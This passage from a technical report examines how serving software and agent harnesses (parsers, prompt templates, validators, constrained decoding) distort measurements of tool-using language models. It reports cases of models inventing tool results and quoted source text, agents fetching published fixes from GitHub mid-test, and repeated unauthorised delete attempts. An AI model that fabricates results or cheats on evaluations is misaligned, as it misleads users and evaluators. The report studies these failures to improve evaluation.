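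The harness can also steer a model away from a safe policy. In one of LIMBO's wrappers, models were told that the wrapper would check before allowing an identical retry. With this assurance, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about requests in flight in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. The model could still have asked for help, but the promised check could not detect the danger.

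## Tool calls the harness loses and results the model invents

When a network delivers a request twice, the environment records an action the model never chose. A harness can also lose a tool call the model made, which makes the model look passive. If the model then reports a result it never received, it looks dishonest as well.

### How a call disappears without an error

The software that serves a model uses a *prompt template* to turn the conversation and tool descriptions into one long text. The template usually includes instructions for writing a tool call, such as putting it between a particular pair of tags. If the model writes its call in a format the parser doesn't recognize, the parser passes the whole reply on as ordinary text.

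When the parser misses a tool call, the server raises no error. It reports a successful request and returns some text with an empty list of tool calls, as it would if the model had answered in words. The model gets no sign that anything went wrong, and the run often ends there. A strict argument validator, by contrast, logs the rejected call and can send the model an error to react to.

Operators can easily pair a model with the wrong tool-call parser. vLLM is a widely used program for serving open models. Its *Tool Calling* documentation lists more than twenty parsers for different model families, and the operator has to pick one when starting the server. In automatic mode, the model generates unconstrained text and the parser extracts any calls from it.

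vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how a developer traced a mismatch of this kind. On Moonshot AI's own service, the model Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls in a test of 4,000 requests. On vLLM, it made 218. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation in plain text instead of replying to it. In addition, vLLM's handling of empty messages put stray program code into some prompts. The parser also discarded valid calls if their identifier read "search:2" instead of "functions.search:2". After repairs to the template, the model made 1,007 valid calls.

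Only the parser fault lost calls the model had written. The prompt faults changed what the model wrote, so searching its replies for lost calls would not have revealed those faults.

### Changing the template and the parser

Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, measured how far a mismatched template and parser can distort a benchmark. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, on parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which scores tool calls. vLLM's documentation recommends a parser called Hermes for the Qwen2.5 family. With that parser and the documented template, the model scored 0.00 on both a set of single calls and a set of multi-step tasks. With a template and parser designed for this model, it scored 0.96 on the single calls and 0.19 on the multi-step tasks. The weights, test cases, generation settings and scorer stayed the same.

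To find out which part mattered, Wang and Sang tried all four combinations on 200 cases and counted how often the parser extracted a call from the first reply.

| | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes parser | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated parser | 0 | 196 |

Each parser needs its own tags. With the documented template, the model usually wrote its calls as plain JSON, without the tags either parser needed. With the dedicated template, it wrote tags that only the dedicated parser recognised. An evaluator who tried the dedicated parser and the dedicated template separately would have seen no improvement either time, and might have concluded that the model could not call tools.

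The stored replies show that the model could make correct calls. Wang and Sang took the 100 replies behind the 0.00 score on single calls and ran a different extractor over them, without generating any new text. The extractor had no access to the correct answers and did not repair broken JSON. It recovered 97 calls, of which 92 passed the benchmark's official check. This kind of replay works only for single calls, because in a multi-step task a restored call would have changed what the tool returned and what the model wrote next.

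In another replay, Wang and Sang ran vLLM's extraction rules over 4,254 stored first replies and found no calls that the rules accepted but the server had missed. The parser had no bug, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem.

### Telling a lost call from a declined one

A count of zero can also be correct. As a positive control, Wang and Sang sent requests to the same server in "required" mode, which forces the model to produce a tool call. If a correctly named call comes back, the server can process the tool definition and return a structured call. This doesn't show that the parser works in automatic mode, because vLLM enforces the format differently in required mode, so the evaluator also needs the raw text.

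| Automatic mode | Required mode | Raw text in automatic mode | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calls | No valid call | Anything | The server or the tool definition is at fault |
| No calls | Valid call | Contains calls | The parser missed them |
| No calls | Valid call | Contains no calls | The model declined, or something in the harness discouraged or prevented the call |

In the last case, the evaluator should read the exact prompt before concluding that the model declined. Wang and Sang found that the template for DeepSeek-Coder never inserted the tool descriptions, so the model had no information that tools were available.

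The size of the error can depend on the model. Wang and Sang gave five sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder 100 programming problems and a tool for testing code. With the Hermes parser, the server reported no calls at any size. But the number of replies containing what looked like a call to the tool rose from 0 for the smallest model to 4, 21, 36 and 80 for the largest. The zero was therefore roughly accurate for the smallest model and badly wrong for the largest. Anyone comparing the five would have missed a large difference in how often they tried to use the tool. (The count of lost calls comes from a text pattern that was right in 36 of 40 flagged replies checked by people, so it is approximate.)

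The recommended parser did work for some models in the family. With the same template, it parsed between 1 and 88 calls per 100 problems from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-Instruct models, and the count again rose with model size. An evaluator could have checked the setup on one of the larger Instruct models, found that it worked, and then recorded a false zero for the coding model.

When a model seems reluctant to use a tool, a natural response is to instruct it more firmly. Wang and Sang tried this on the smallest coding model by changing the instruction from optional to mandatory. The server still reported no calls, and the number of problems solved fell from 31 to 15. From those numbers alone, the model would have seemed both unwilling to use the tool and less capable.

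### Restored calls without better results

Recovering lost calls corrects the claim that a model did nothing, but it may not change how many tasks the model completes. On 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the mismatched setup executed no calls, although 789 of the model's replies contained what looked like a call. The matched setup executed 636 calls and reached a tool in 103 tasks. Solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which Wang and Sang do not treat as evidence of a gain.

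The agent solved the original seven tasks without running any tools, presumably because the correct final state required no change. The test was also too weak to detect a small improvement. Only three tasks had different outcomes in the two setups, and an exact paired test on three tasks cannot give a p-value below 0.25. A model this small may be unable to solve most of these tasks even when its tools work.

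Wang and Sang also tested whether a mismatched parser affects training by training the same 7B model twice with reinforcement learning, changing only the parser. With the mismatched parser, the training software executed 10 tool calls in 150 steps, although the model produced about 8,700 outputs that looked like calls. With the matched parser, the software executed 16,844.

Despite this difference, they detected no benefit from the repair. On 542 new coding problems, the model trained with the matched parser solved 427 and the other solved 430, the same number both had solved before training. That evaluation ran the models' code automatically, so they did not need to call the tool. In a later evaluation where the models had to call the tool themselves, both solved 248.

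In principle, training with a faulty parser could teach a model that calling tools is pointless, which would turn the artifact into a real trait of the model. This experiment showed no sign of that. The model trained with the mismatched parser called the tool on 50 problems, compared with 47 for the other trained model and 46 for the untrained one. But the experiment used one small model and one short training run of each kind, so it is weak evidence about the effects of longer training.

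### Constraining what the model can write

The loops in which a validator keeps rejecting a call could suggest that evaluators should make harnesses less strict. Strictness can help, though, if the harness applies it while the model is writing. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns each possible next token a probability. *Constrained decoding* removes the tokens that could not lead to a permitted call and divides the probability among the rest. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of permitted tokens, the new probability is

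p′(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(a) over all a in A) if t is in A, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model has just written the snapshot's identifier in a delete call. It gives a probability of 0.70 to a comma, which would begin an extra "reason" field, and 0.25 to the closing bracket. If the schema allows no more fields, the bracket is the only permitted token, and its probability becomes 1. The model finishes a valid call, and the tool deletes the snapshot on the first attempt.

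Constrained decoding prevents the model from generating an invalid call, so the log contains no error or retry. A validator can only reject a call after the model has finished it.

Wang and Sang found that such a constraint helped Llama-3.1-8B a lot. The model had one tool, which ran tests on its code. On 23 of 100 problems, it instead tried to call the function the problem asked it to write, such as a password-strength checker. They tried several remedies.

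| Setup | Calls to the wrong function | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Short tool description | 23 | 49 |
| Fuller tool description | 22 | 49 |
| Short description, with an instruction to reason first | 59 | 24 |
| Official template | 22 | 44 |
| Official template with constrained decoding | 0 | 61 |

Adding the constraint to the official template let the model solve 18 problems it had failed before, and it failed only one it had previously solved. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A validator could also have stopped the wrong calls from running, but the model would then have had to work out its mistake from an error message.

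The result probably overstates what constraints can do with several tools. When only one tool is available, blocking every other name prevents the model from choosing the wrong tool. With ten tools, a constraint would block invented names, but the model could still choose the wrong tool from the ten. The constraint also doesn't ensure that the arguments are correct. vLLM guarantees a call that software can parse, "not a high-quality one". If the model picks the wrong snapshot to delete, constrained decoding will still produce a well-formed request to delete it.

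Constraints can also hide a model's tendencies from an evaluator. Llama still confused the two functions when nothing prevented it, so its zero reflects both the model and the constraint. Moonshot's service restricts Kimi K2 to the tools offered in each request, and recorded no invalid calls. On vLLM, which had no such restriction, 318 of the model's 1,325 calls were still invalid after the repairs. vLLM attributes this to the model calling tools from earlier in the conversation that were no longer available. An evaluator who tested Kimi K2 only through Moonshot's service would not see that tendency.

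Evaluators can also easily think a constraint is active when it isn't. In vLLM, developers request one by setting the `strict` field to true. According to an earlier version of vLLM's *Tool Calling*, the server accepted this field but ignored it. According to the newer version, the field activates the constraint in automatic mode if the chosen parser supports it. Two evaluators could therefore publish identical settings but run different tests, so they should also report the version of the serving software.

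### A constraint that prevented tool use

An output schema can block the tool calls an evaluator wants to observe. For *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) built an agent that looks up values in electronic component datasheets. They attached a schema for the final answer to every request to get well-formed answers. For Anthropic's models, the schema applied only to the last reply, so the models could still call tools. On the server that ran Qwen, the schema applied from the first token and ruled out the token that begins a tool call.

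Qwen therefore never opened a datasheet. It filled in the answer form and invented the source text it was supposed to quote. The values were still correct, so the scorer passed every one. Ye and Lin later found that their prompts leaked the correct answers, which may explain how a model could get them right without reading anything.

Replaying the stored replies would not have helped, because there were no lost calls to recover. The problem showed up as an empty log of tool calls. Once the researchers removed the constraint and had Qwen submit its answer through a tool, it began to read the datasheets.

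They then wrote two rules that flag correct answers when the agent skipped the tools needed to find or check them. The rules flagged none of 207 ordinary successful runs and all 50 runs with a planted failure. Catching all 50 is weak evidence, because the researchers planted those failures by removing the tools the rules look for. The rules also miss an agent that opens the wrong document and answers from it.

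### When the model reports a result it never received

The harness may have made an invented result likely, even when the result looks like clear dishonesty. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* provides the most detailed evidence. In it, Gurram ran 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The share of runs in which an agent reported a tool's result without running any tool ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are probably underestimates, because the rule for identifying invented results missed about a third of the cases that a model judge found.

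The harness expected the model to write a tool call, wait for the result and then write a final answer. But it set no stop sequence (text at which generation halts), so the model could write an answer without waiting for the result. When a reply contained both a tool call and an answer, the parser accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a proprietary model appeared to call no tool.

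Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its native format for tool calls.

The models still behaved differently under the same rules. GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs. Gemini-2.0-Flash called none in 190 of 200 runs, and a model judge found invented results in 131 of those 190. GPT-4o-mini called none in 120 runs, but the judge found invented results in only 29 of them. The harness allowed every model to invent results, but some did so far more often than others, so the failure is an interaction between model and harness.

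The invented temperature or appointment gives the user false information whatever caused it, but it is weak evidence of dishonesty. The model wrote the result before the tool could have run, and the harness gave it no later chance to correct itself. A better test would use a harness that returns an error or an empty result and then lets the model continue. If the model still reports a temperature, it does so after receiving that error or empty result.

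*ToolFailBench* (2026) shows the risk of labelling such runs from the log alone. Two of the tested models, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, never executed a valid call on tasks that required a tool, yet some of their answers cited a tool by name and gave plausible values. The benchmark classifies both as having skipped the tool, but this could be wrong for Mistral because the parser may have lost some of its calls. The benchmark reports both models separately from its main ranking.

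### Scores that reward invented results

Many scorers cannot detect an invented result. Gurram scored the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash with a text heuristic, which gave it 63.4%, and a structured validator, which gave it 5.6%. The heuristic compared each answer with a stored reference, but the references only described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai". An answer could pass just by mentioning Mumbai. The validator checked which tools ran and with what arguments, whether the environment ended in the right state, and whether the values in the answer matched the correct tool output.

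The 63.4% is a scorer artifact. The 5.6% fairly measures how often the model succeeded in this harness, but not its general ability to use tools, because no tool ran in 94% of those runs. Fixing the scorer but not the parser would have replaced a score that was far too high with one that probably makes the model look far worse than it is.

Human annotators given the same references as the heuristic made the same mistake. Three annotators labelled a sample of runs, and their majority verdict differed from the validator's in 18 cases. In eight of those, the agent had described a plausible result without running a tool. A check against the correct tool outputs supported the validator in 16 of the 18 cases and was inconclusive in the other two.

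Lost calls can also make a model look robust. In a separate experiment, Gurram replaced one argument in the first tool call with a wrong but valid value, such as a different city. This raised the error rate by 25 to 36 percentage points for five of the seven models tested. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, it rose by only 0.6 points, because there was rarely a call to corrupt and the model was already failing about 95% of the time. Similarly, if a model in a safety test wrote a harmful action and a final answer together, this harness would never run the action, and an evaluator who counted only executed calls would miss it.

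### When the results get lost on the way back

A tool call can also run normally without its result reaching the model. *When Tool Calls Succeed But Nothing Happens* (Bob, 2026) describes an automated coding system in which GLM-5.1 accomplished nothing in 9 of 13 sessions, which at first looked like a lack of ability. The transcripts showed that the model made about 20 sensible tool calls per session, all of which returned no output and no error message.

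Bob concluded that the provider was dropping the results. The related model GLM-5-turbo used the same provider but was idle in only 9% of its sessions, so the fault seemed to affect only the route to GLM-5.1. Running GLM-5.1 through a different provider would have been a better test, but Bob removed the model from the system instead.

After about 20 empty results, GLM-5.1 wrote that its tool calls were completing but their output was not reaching it, then stopped without inventing any output. This report was accurate, but the performance statistics counted the session as another in which the model had done nothing.

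## Testing the cause by changing one component

Running GLM-5.1 on the same tasks through another provider would have changed only one component, so a clear difference in the results would have suggested that the provider was the cause. Evaluators can test a validator, an error message, a retry cap or a tool description in the same way.

### Setting up the test

The evaluator should first write down the rival explanations and what each one predicts. Suppose a scanner reports that an agent keeps sending delete commands, and the evaluator plans to replace a strict validator with a lenient one that ignores unknown fields.

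| Explanation | Attempts under the lenient validator | Records deleted under the lenient validator |
|---|---|---|
| The strict validator was rejecting a harmless extra field | About one per task | Only those the user asked for |
| The model tries to delete more than it should | Still many | More than the user asked for |
| The model repeats calls whatever the tool returns | Still many | Only those the user asked for, if repeating a call has no further effect |

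The test has to measure attempts and effects separately, because counting attempts alone would not distinguish a model that tries to delete too much from one that is just stuck.

Both runs of a task should start from the same saved state, with the same model version, sampling settings, time limit and network access. If the lenient run starts from the database that the strict run left behind, the record may already be gone. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded early runs of a coding test because agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had used their network access to fetch the published fix from GitHub in 71% of trials. Alternating between the two settings also helps keep a change in the provider's service from affecting only one of them.

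The change can be very small. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which the harness either leaves an error inside the tool's message or restates it as a note in a user turn, while the model and the tool stay the same. The experiment scores whether the model repeats the failed call, which is the right response only when repetition is safe. After a permission error, the model should stop and tell the user, so the evaluator must decide before the runs whether a repeated call counts as good or bad behaviour.

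*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a taxonomy of coding agents based on their source code, points out that a harness's features also depend on one another. For example, a retry cap has no effect if every call succeeds, so an evaluator who tests the cap with a lenient validator may wrongly conclude that it never matters.

Finally, the evaluator should check that the agent encountered the change. In the experiment that corrupted an agent's first tool call, Gemini-2.0-Flash seemed almost unaffected because the harness rarely executed any of its calls. One response is to analyse only the task pairs in which the altered run executed a call and no call failed validation. Across all models, the error rate in these 376 pairs rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. But pairs selected by what happened after the change may differ from the rest in other ways, so *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* presents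 the figure as descriptive.

If the evaluator suspects that the harness is losing calls, they can start with a positive control and a replay of stored outputs, which take less work than a new experiment.

### A worked example with two models

In a constructed example, an evaluator gives models A and B the same 100 deletion tasks, once with a strict validator and once with a lenient one. A scanner flags any run with three or more delete attempts.

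| Flagged runs out of 100 | Strict validator | Lenient validator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Model B | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The strict validator adds 38 percentage points to model A's rate but only one to model B's. The difference of differences is

(40 − 2) − (3 − 2) = 37 percentage points

Because each model attempted every task under both validators, the evaluator can compare the results task by task. Here are the results for model A:

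| | Flagged under lenient | Not flagged under lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged under strict | 1 | 39 |
| Not flagged under strict | 1 | 59 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the 40 tasks whose result changed. If the validator made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a fair coin landing heads or tails. There is one way for all 40 to go in a given direction and 40 ways for all but one to do so. Doubling the total, because the imbalance could have been in either direction, gives

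p = 2 × (1 + 40) / 2^40 ≈ 7.5 × 10⁻¹¹

Chance therefore doesn't plausibly explain model A's result. For model B, suppose the scanner flagged two tasks only under the strict validator and one only under the lenient validator. The same test gives p = 1, so there is no evidence that the validator affected model B.

These tests treat each model separately, so a small p-value for one and a large one for the other do not show that the validator affected them differently. Two models could respond almost identically, with one result just reaching significance and the other just missing it. The evaluator needs a confidence interval for the difference between the two models' changes. If those changes are uncorrelated across tasks, the 95% interval here is about 27 to 47 points, well above zero. With real data, the evaluator can avoid that assumption by repeatedly resampling whole tasks, keeping each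 task's four results together, and recalculating the difference each time.

With more models and harnesses, a regression can estimate how much a harness's effect depends on the model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports such a regression for a test of general assistant tasks. Switching to one of its harnesses helps the reference model, with a coefficient of +1.285. The interaction term for Haiku is −2.129, so the same switch hurts Haiku, with a net coefficient of −0.844.

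The flags in the worked example come from a model-harness interaction because neither the model nor the harness explains them alone. Model A's flags almost disappear under the lenient validator, so they do not show that model A is generally prone to repeated deletion. Model B has few flags under the strict validator, so strict validation does not generally cause repeated deletion either. The flags appear when the strict validator checks calls written in model A's style, and changing either the validator or the style would remove most of them.

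The flags still don't show what the agents deleted. If an effect ledger shows that all 400 runs deleted only what the user asked for, the strict validator caused extra attempts but no unrequested deletions. But a drop in flags could hide an increase in harm. Suppose model A names the wrong snapshot. The strict validator might reject the call several times because of an extra field, and the scanner would flag the run. The lenient validator would accept the first call, so the model would delete the wrong snapshot and the scanner would not flag the run.

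The evaluator can then narrow the cause by adding a third setting where the validator stays strict but the error names the rejected field. If model A's flags drop from 40 to about 2, the loops depended on the vague error, and the evaluator can fix them without relaxing the validator. If the flags stay near 40, the model cannot or does not use the field name.

### From a whole harness to one feature

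Different comparisons answer different questions.

| Comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents with different models and different harnesses | Which complete agent did better | Whether the model or the harness made the difference |
| One model in two complete harnesses | Whether the choice of harness matters for that model | Which feature matters, and whether other models would respond similarly |
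| One model with one feature changed | Whether that feature matters for that model in that harness | Whether it matters for other models or in other harnesses |
| Several models, each with and without the change | Whether the effect depends on the model | Which trait of the model is responsible |
| Several models in one harness | How they compare in that harness | Whether their order would change in another |

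Liu and Han found that pass rates differed between whole harnesses, then looked for the feature that caused the difference. On 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software repositories, the model Qwen3.8-27B passed 70.1% in the OpenCode harness, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness.

One possible reason was that OpenCode had a shorter time limit than Claude Code, but none of its runs on these tasks had reached that limit. Some runs had reached it on a separate set of 45 harder tasks, but giving OpenCode the longer limit changed the number of passes by only one.

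Another possible reason was the cap on the length of a single reply. Claude Code asks the model to continue after the cap cuts off a reply, but OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended when a reply hit the cap, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han took 73 tasks on which an OpenCode run had ended this way and reran each one twice with the original cap and twice with a higher one. Passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with the higher cap (p = 0.076), which supports the explanation but does not confirm it.

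They ran both settings again instead of comparing the higher cap with the original failures. This was a good choice because they had picked tasks on which something had gone wrong, and such tasks tend to go better the second time even if nothing changes. Rerunning both kept this tendency from favouring either setting.

### Running the same setup twice

Agents often give different results when the same setup is rerun, so an evaluator needs to know how much those results vary. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness flipped a median of 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Rerunning the same harness also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%.

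A single comparison can mislead, even on a large test. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. When they repeated the test, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, a statistically significant difference. Across both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

Small tests cannot detect modest effects. If 13% of outcomes change, two runs of 45 tasks differ on about six of them. Even if all six passed only under the same harness, McNemar's test would give p = 2/2⁶ ≈ 0.03. If five passed only under one harness and one only under the other, p would be about 0.22. According to Liu and Han, a test with 445 tasks has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points. In the worked example, 100 tasks were more than enough because the effect was very large.

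In a safety test, the rerun should repeat the whole comparison for each model. If model A had 40 flags under the strict validator in one run and 15 in the next, the evaluator would still have evidence of an effect but would be much less certain of its size.

### Valid completions and interaction residuals

*When Agents Fail* (October 2026) measures interactions across a larger set of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues analysed 52,168 trajectories from 111 combinations of model, harness and test condition. The main comparison runs three models in four harnesses on six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task.

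The study separates solving a task from finishing properly. The *valid completion rate* is

attempts that end normally and return a result the evaluator can score / all attempts

The result doesn't have to be correct. An *interaction residual* then measures how far a pairing's rate departs from what the averages for its model and harness would predict:

residual = rate for the pairing − model's average − harness's average + overall average

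MiniMax M3 in OpenCode had a valid completion rate of 91.7%. The model averaged 74.3% across harnesses, OpenCode averaged 88.5% across models, and the overall average was 79.0%. The residual is therefore

91.7 − 74.3 − 88.5 + 79.0 = +7.9 points

MiniMax M3 completed more runs in OpenCode than predicted from the model's average and OpenCode's average. Kimi K2.7 in the Pi CLI harness exceeded its prediction by slightly more, with a residual of +8.7.

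Residuals are on a different scale from the difference of differences. In the worked example, the residual for model A under the strict validator is 40 − 21 − 21.5 + 11.75 = 9.25, a quarter of the difference of differences, which is 37. Readers who see only the residual may therefore underestimate an interaction.

A residual also depends on which other models and harnesses are in the study. On the coding benchmark, the residual for Kimi K2.7 in the DeepAgents harness was −13.4 with three models and −20.0 with a fourth added, although Kimi's results were the same. Averaging across benchmarks can also hide interactions. In Codex CLI, Kimi's residual was −17.6 on the coding tasks but +14.4 on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long contexts. Its average over all six benchmarks was only +0.1.

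Changing the harness could reverse the order of two models. On the coding tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in Codex CLI, but MiniMax M3 led by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. OpenCode ranked first on combined scores across the three main models, although Codex CLI ranked first for one of them, Qwen3.6.

A model can have a high valid completion rate and still do very poor work. On ClawMark, which simulates several days of office work, Kimi completed every run validly in Codex CLI but scored 12.0 out of 100. In DeepAgents, it completed 53.3% of runs validly and scored 58.7. Its residual for valid completion in Codex CLI was +8.0, so an evaluator looking only at that measure would think the model and harness worked well together.

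Zhang and colleagues examined whether empty replies explained Kimi's low scores. In these replies, the reasoning stated an intention to act, but there was no tool call or visible text. They occurred in 40.5% of Kimi's attempts in Pi CLI and 6.75% in Codex CLI, the two harnesses where it scored about 12, and never in the other two. But within each of those two harnesses, attempts with empty replies scored less than 1.3 points below the others. The empty replies therefore probably explain little of the low scores, and something else must have lowered the scores of the attempts without them.

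### A missing tool in Harness-Bench

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) compared seven harnesses on 300 simulated work tasks. It tested ten models on the 274 general tasks and seven models on the 26 tasks involving images or other media. For nine of the ten models, the average score on the general tasks differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points between the best and worst harness. For the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was 39.2 points, from 65.1 in OpenCode to 25.9 in Goose.

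Part of the reason may be the tools each harness provides. In 261 inspected runs per harness, Qwen called unavailable tools 69 times in Goose and never in OpenCode. Of those 69 calls, 68 were to `read` or `read_file`. OpenCode has a `read` tool, while Goose has an image reader and a shell that can read text files. Other models used the shell for this, so the missing tool did not make the work impossible.

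This is good evidence of an interaction, but the unavailable calls cannot account for most of the difference in scores. They occurred on 33 of the 261 inspected tasks. Even if Qwen had scored zero on all 33 and would otherwise have earned full credit, its average would have risen by only 12.6 points.

Other problems must have contributed. Qwen also used an image reader on text files 273 times across 153 tasks. It usually recovered from tool errors, doing so in 40 of 41 cases in an annotated sample, but it did not always make further progress afterward. When running in Goose on a task about restoring certificates, Qwen eventually read the right file and queried the database but never wrote the plan that the remaining steps required.

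An evaluator could test the missing-tool explanation by adding a text reader called `read` to Goose and changing nothing else. Calls to unavailable tools should then almost disappear. If Qwen's score rose close to 65, the missing tool would have been the main cause of the low score. If it stayed near 26, those calls would have been a visible but minor problem. Running other models in the modified harness would show whether only Qwen benefits.

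Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness once. Ordinary variation is unlikely to explain the 39-point difference because it is so large, but many of the smaller differences may not reappear in a rerun.

### Why studies disagree about the harness

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks, for 300 runs in all. For each model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points between harnesses, while token use per solved task differed by a factor of up to about 40. The choice of harness therefore seems to affect token use far more than success.

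With 50 tasks, the 95% interval for the largest difference in pass rates ran from 0 to 18 points, so a substantial effect is still possible. Some of the 40-fold gap in token use may come from how the harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev list among the likely causes. Their figures imply that Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 750 tokens per turn in Goose, surprisingly few for an agent that normally resends its history at each turn. In *Harness-Bench*, Goose used 249,000 tokens per task, only a quarter fewer than OpenCode, although the tasks, models and software versions differ.

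They also found that both models failed in similar ways within each harness, and attributed this to the harness. Some of these patterns follow from the harness settings. For example, OpenHands runs sometimes failed by reaching a 40-turn cap, which OpenCode did not have.

Studies also differ in what they vary when they "change the harness". LIMBO gave its harnesses the same instructions and mostly the same tools, which helps explain why the harness accounted for so little of the variation in duplicates. Other studies compare complete products, along with the software that connects them to the test. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so a poor connection can cause a low score that gets blamed on the harness.

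The size of the harness effect also depends on which outcome is measured. On *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode and Codex running GLM-5.3 differed by only 1.8 points in average score, but by 13.5 points in the share of tasks that earned full credit.

Finally, studies differ in which models and harnesses they pair. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and Han happened to use the same 45 hard coding tasks. Zhang and colleagues found gaps of up to 38 points between harnesses running the same model, while Liu and Han's largest gap was about 14. The only pairing clearly common to both studies, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in OpenCode, had similar pass rates of 22.2% and 24.4%. The 38-point gap came from Kimi K2.7, which passed 48.9% of attempts in OpenCode but 10.6% in Codex CLI, where only 39% of its attempts ended in a valid completion. A study that includes a few such breakdowns will find a much larger harness effect than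 a study of well-matched pairings.

### Using one harness for every model

Testing every model in every harness is expensive, but evaluators can instead run all the models in one harness. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven agent benchmarks into a shared harness, kept their original tasks and success criteria, and tested 15 models in more than 400,000 runs.

The new scores often differed greatly from the published ones, in both directions. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on a set of database tasks rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, apparently because structured tool calls replaced a text format that had caused parsing failures. DeepSeek-V3.2's score fell by 35.5 points on τ²-bench's retail tasks. On the older τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o had led GPT-3.5-Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0%, but in the common harness it trailed by 28.7% to 55.7%. The comparison uses previously published scores, so conditions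 other than the harness may also have differed between the two sets of runs.

Running every model in a common harness removes software differences as a source of confusion. The main objection is that the harness may still suit some models better than others. In the worked example, model A gets 40 flags and model B gets 3 when both use a strict validator, but each gets 2 when both use a lenient one, so model A looks dangerous only under the strict validator.

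Some features of the common harness in *UniACE* could affect how models rank. It allows each agent 20 steps, and running out of steps accounted for 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 24.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Parsing errors made up another 37.8% of DeepSeek's failures. With a higher limit or a different call format, both models might do better relative to the others. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a particular action format or retry policy may help one model and not another. They describe the common harness as a way to make such choices explicit, not to remove their effects. An evaluator could check a ranking by raising the step limit for every model and seeing whether the order changes.

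Running each model in its developer's harness doesn't isolate the cause, because the model and the harness change together. A developer's harness also isn't necessarily the best one for its model. Of the 45 hardest tasks in Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 in Anthropic's Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

The choice of harness affected safety scores too. On Agent-SafetyBench, the share of interactions scored as safe fell from 31.2% to 21.0% for Llama-3.1-70B after the move to the common harness, and from 37.3% to 22.9% for Qwen2.5-72B. Based on the runs, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the new tool interface let more actions execute, including unsafe ones that parsing failures had previously blocked. If so, those failures had made the models look safer under the original harness.

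## Judging harmful behaviour that the harness provoked

When a parsing failure blocks an unsafe action, the model has still tried to take it. The main objection to calling repeated delete calls a harness artifact is therefore that the agent has shown a disposition to delete, even if the harness rejected every call.

### The argument from blocked attempts

The argument has three premises:

1. A disposition is a tendency to choose certain actions in certain circumstances, and a tool call records such a choice.
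2. The harness rejects a call only after the model has chosen it, so the rejection cannot change what the choice reveals.
3. A model that sends the call again has made the choice again, so every repeat adds evidence.

If all three hold, seven rejected delete calls are strong evidence of a destructive model.

A tool call records a choice, but "deleting something" is too vague a description of that choice. If the user asked for the deletion, a careful model and a destructive one would both make the call, so the call doesn't distinguish them.

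It is also true that a rejection cannot change what the first attempt reveals. Later attempts are different, because by then the rejection is in the model's context and may be the reason for the next call. Repeats can therefore add much less evidence than the argument assumes. Bayes' rule shows how large the difference can be:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence from a destructive model / chance of it from a careful model)

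Suppose an evaluator puts the odds that a model is destructive at 1 to 100, and a destructive model is ten times as likely as a careful one to send a particular unauthorised delete call. One such call raises the odds to 1 to 10. Seven independent calls would raise them to 100,000 to 1. But if a vague error would make either kind of model repeat the call, the six repeats give no further evidence that the model is destructive, and the odds stay at 1 to 10.

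A repeated delete call does add evidence if a careful model would have stopped after the first error. A model that gets the error "invalid arguments" has no reason to think the deletion is forbidden, but one that gets "you may not delete this record" does. If the harness normally asks a person to approve each delete call, sending the call may also be a way of asking for permission.

The objection is still right about something important. An unauthorised attempt is evidence about the model whether or not it succeeds.

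### Four cases that look alike in a log

| Case | Evidence that identifies it | What it supports about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised deletion with malformed arguments | Every attempt names something the user asked to delete, and the errors concern only the format | It handles this tool's format or errors poorly |
| Unauthorised deletion that the harness blocked | The target lies outside the request, and the model had enough information to know this | It tends to exceed its instructions in this setting |
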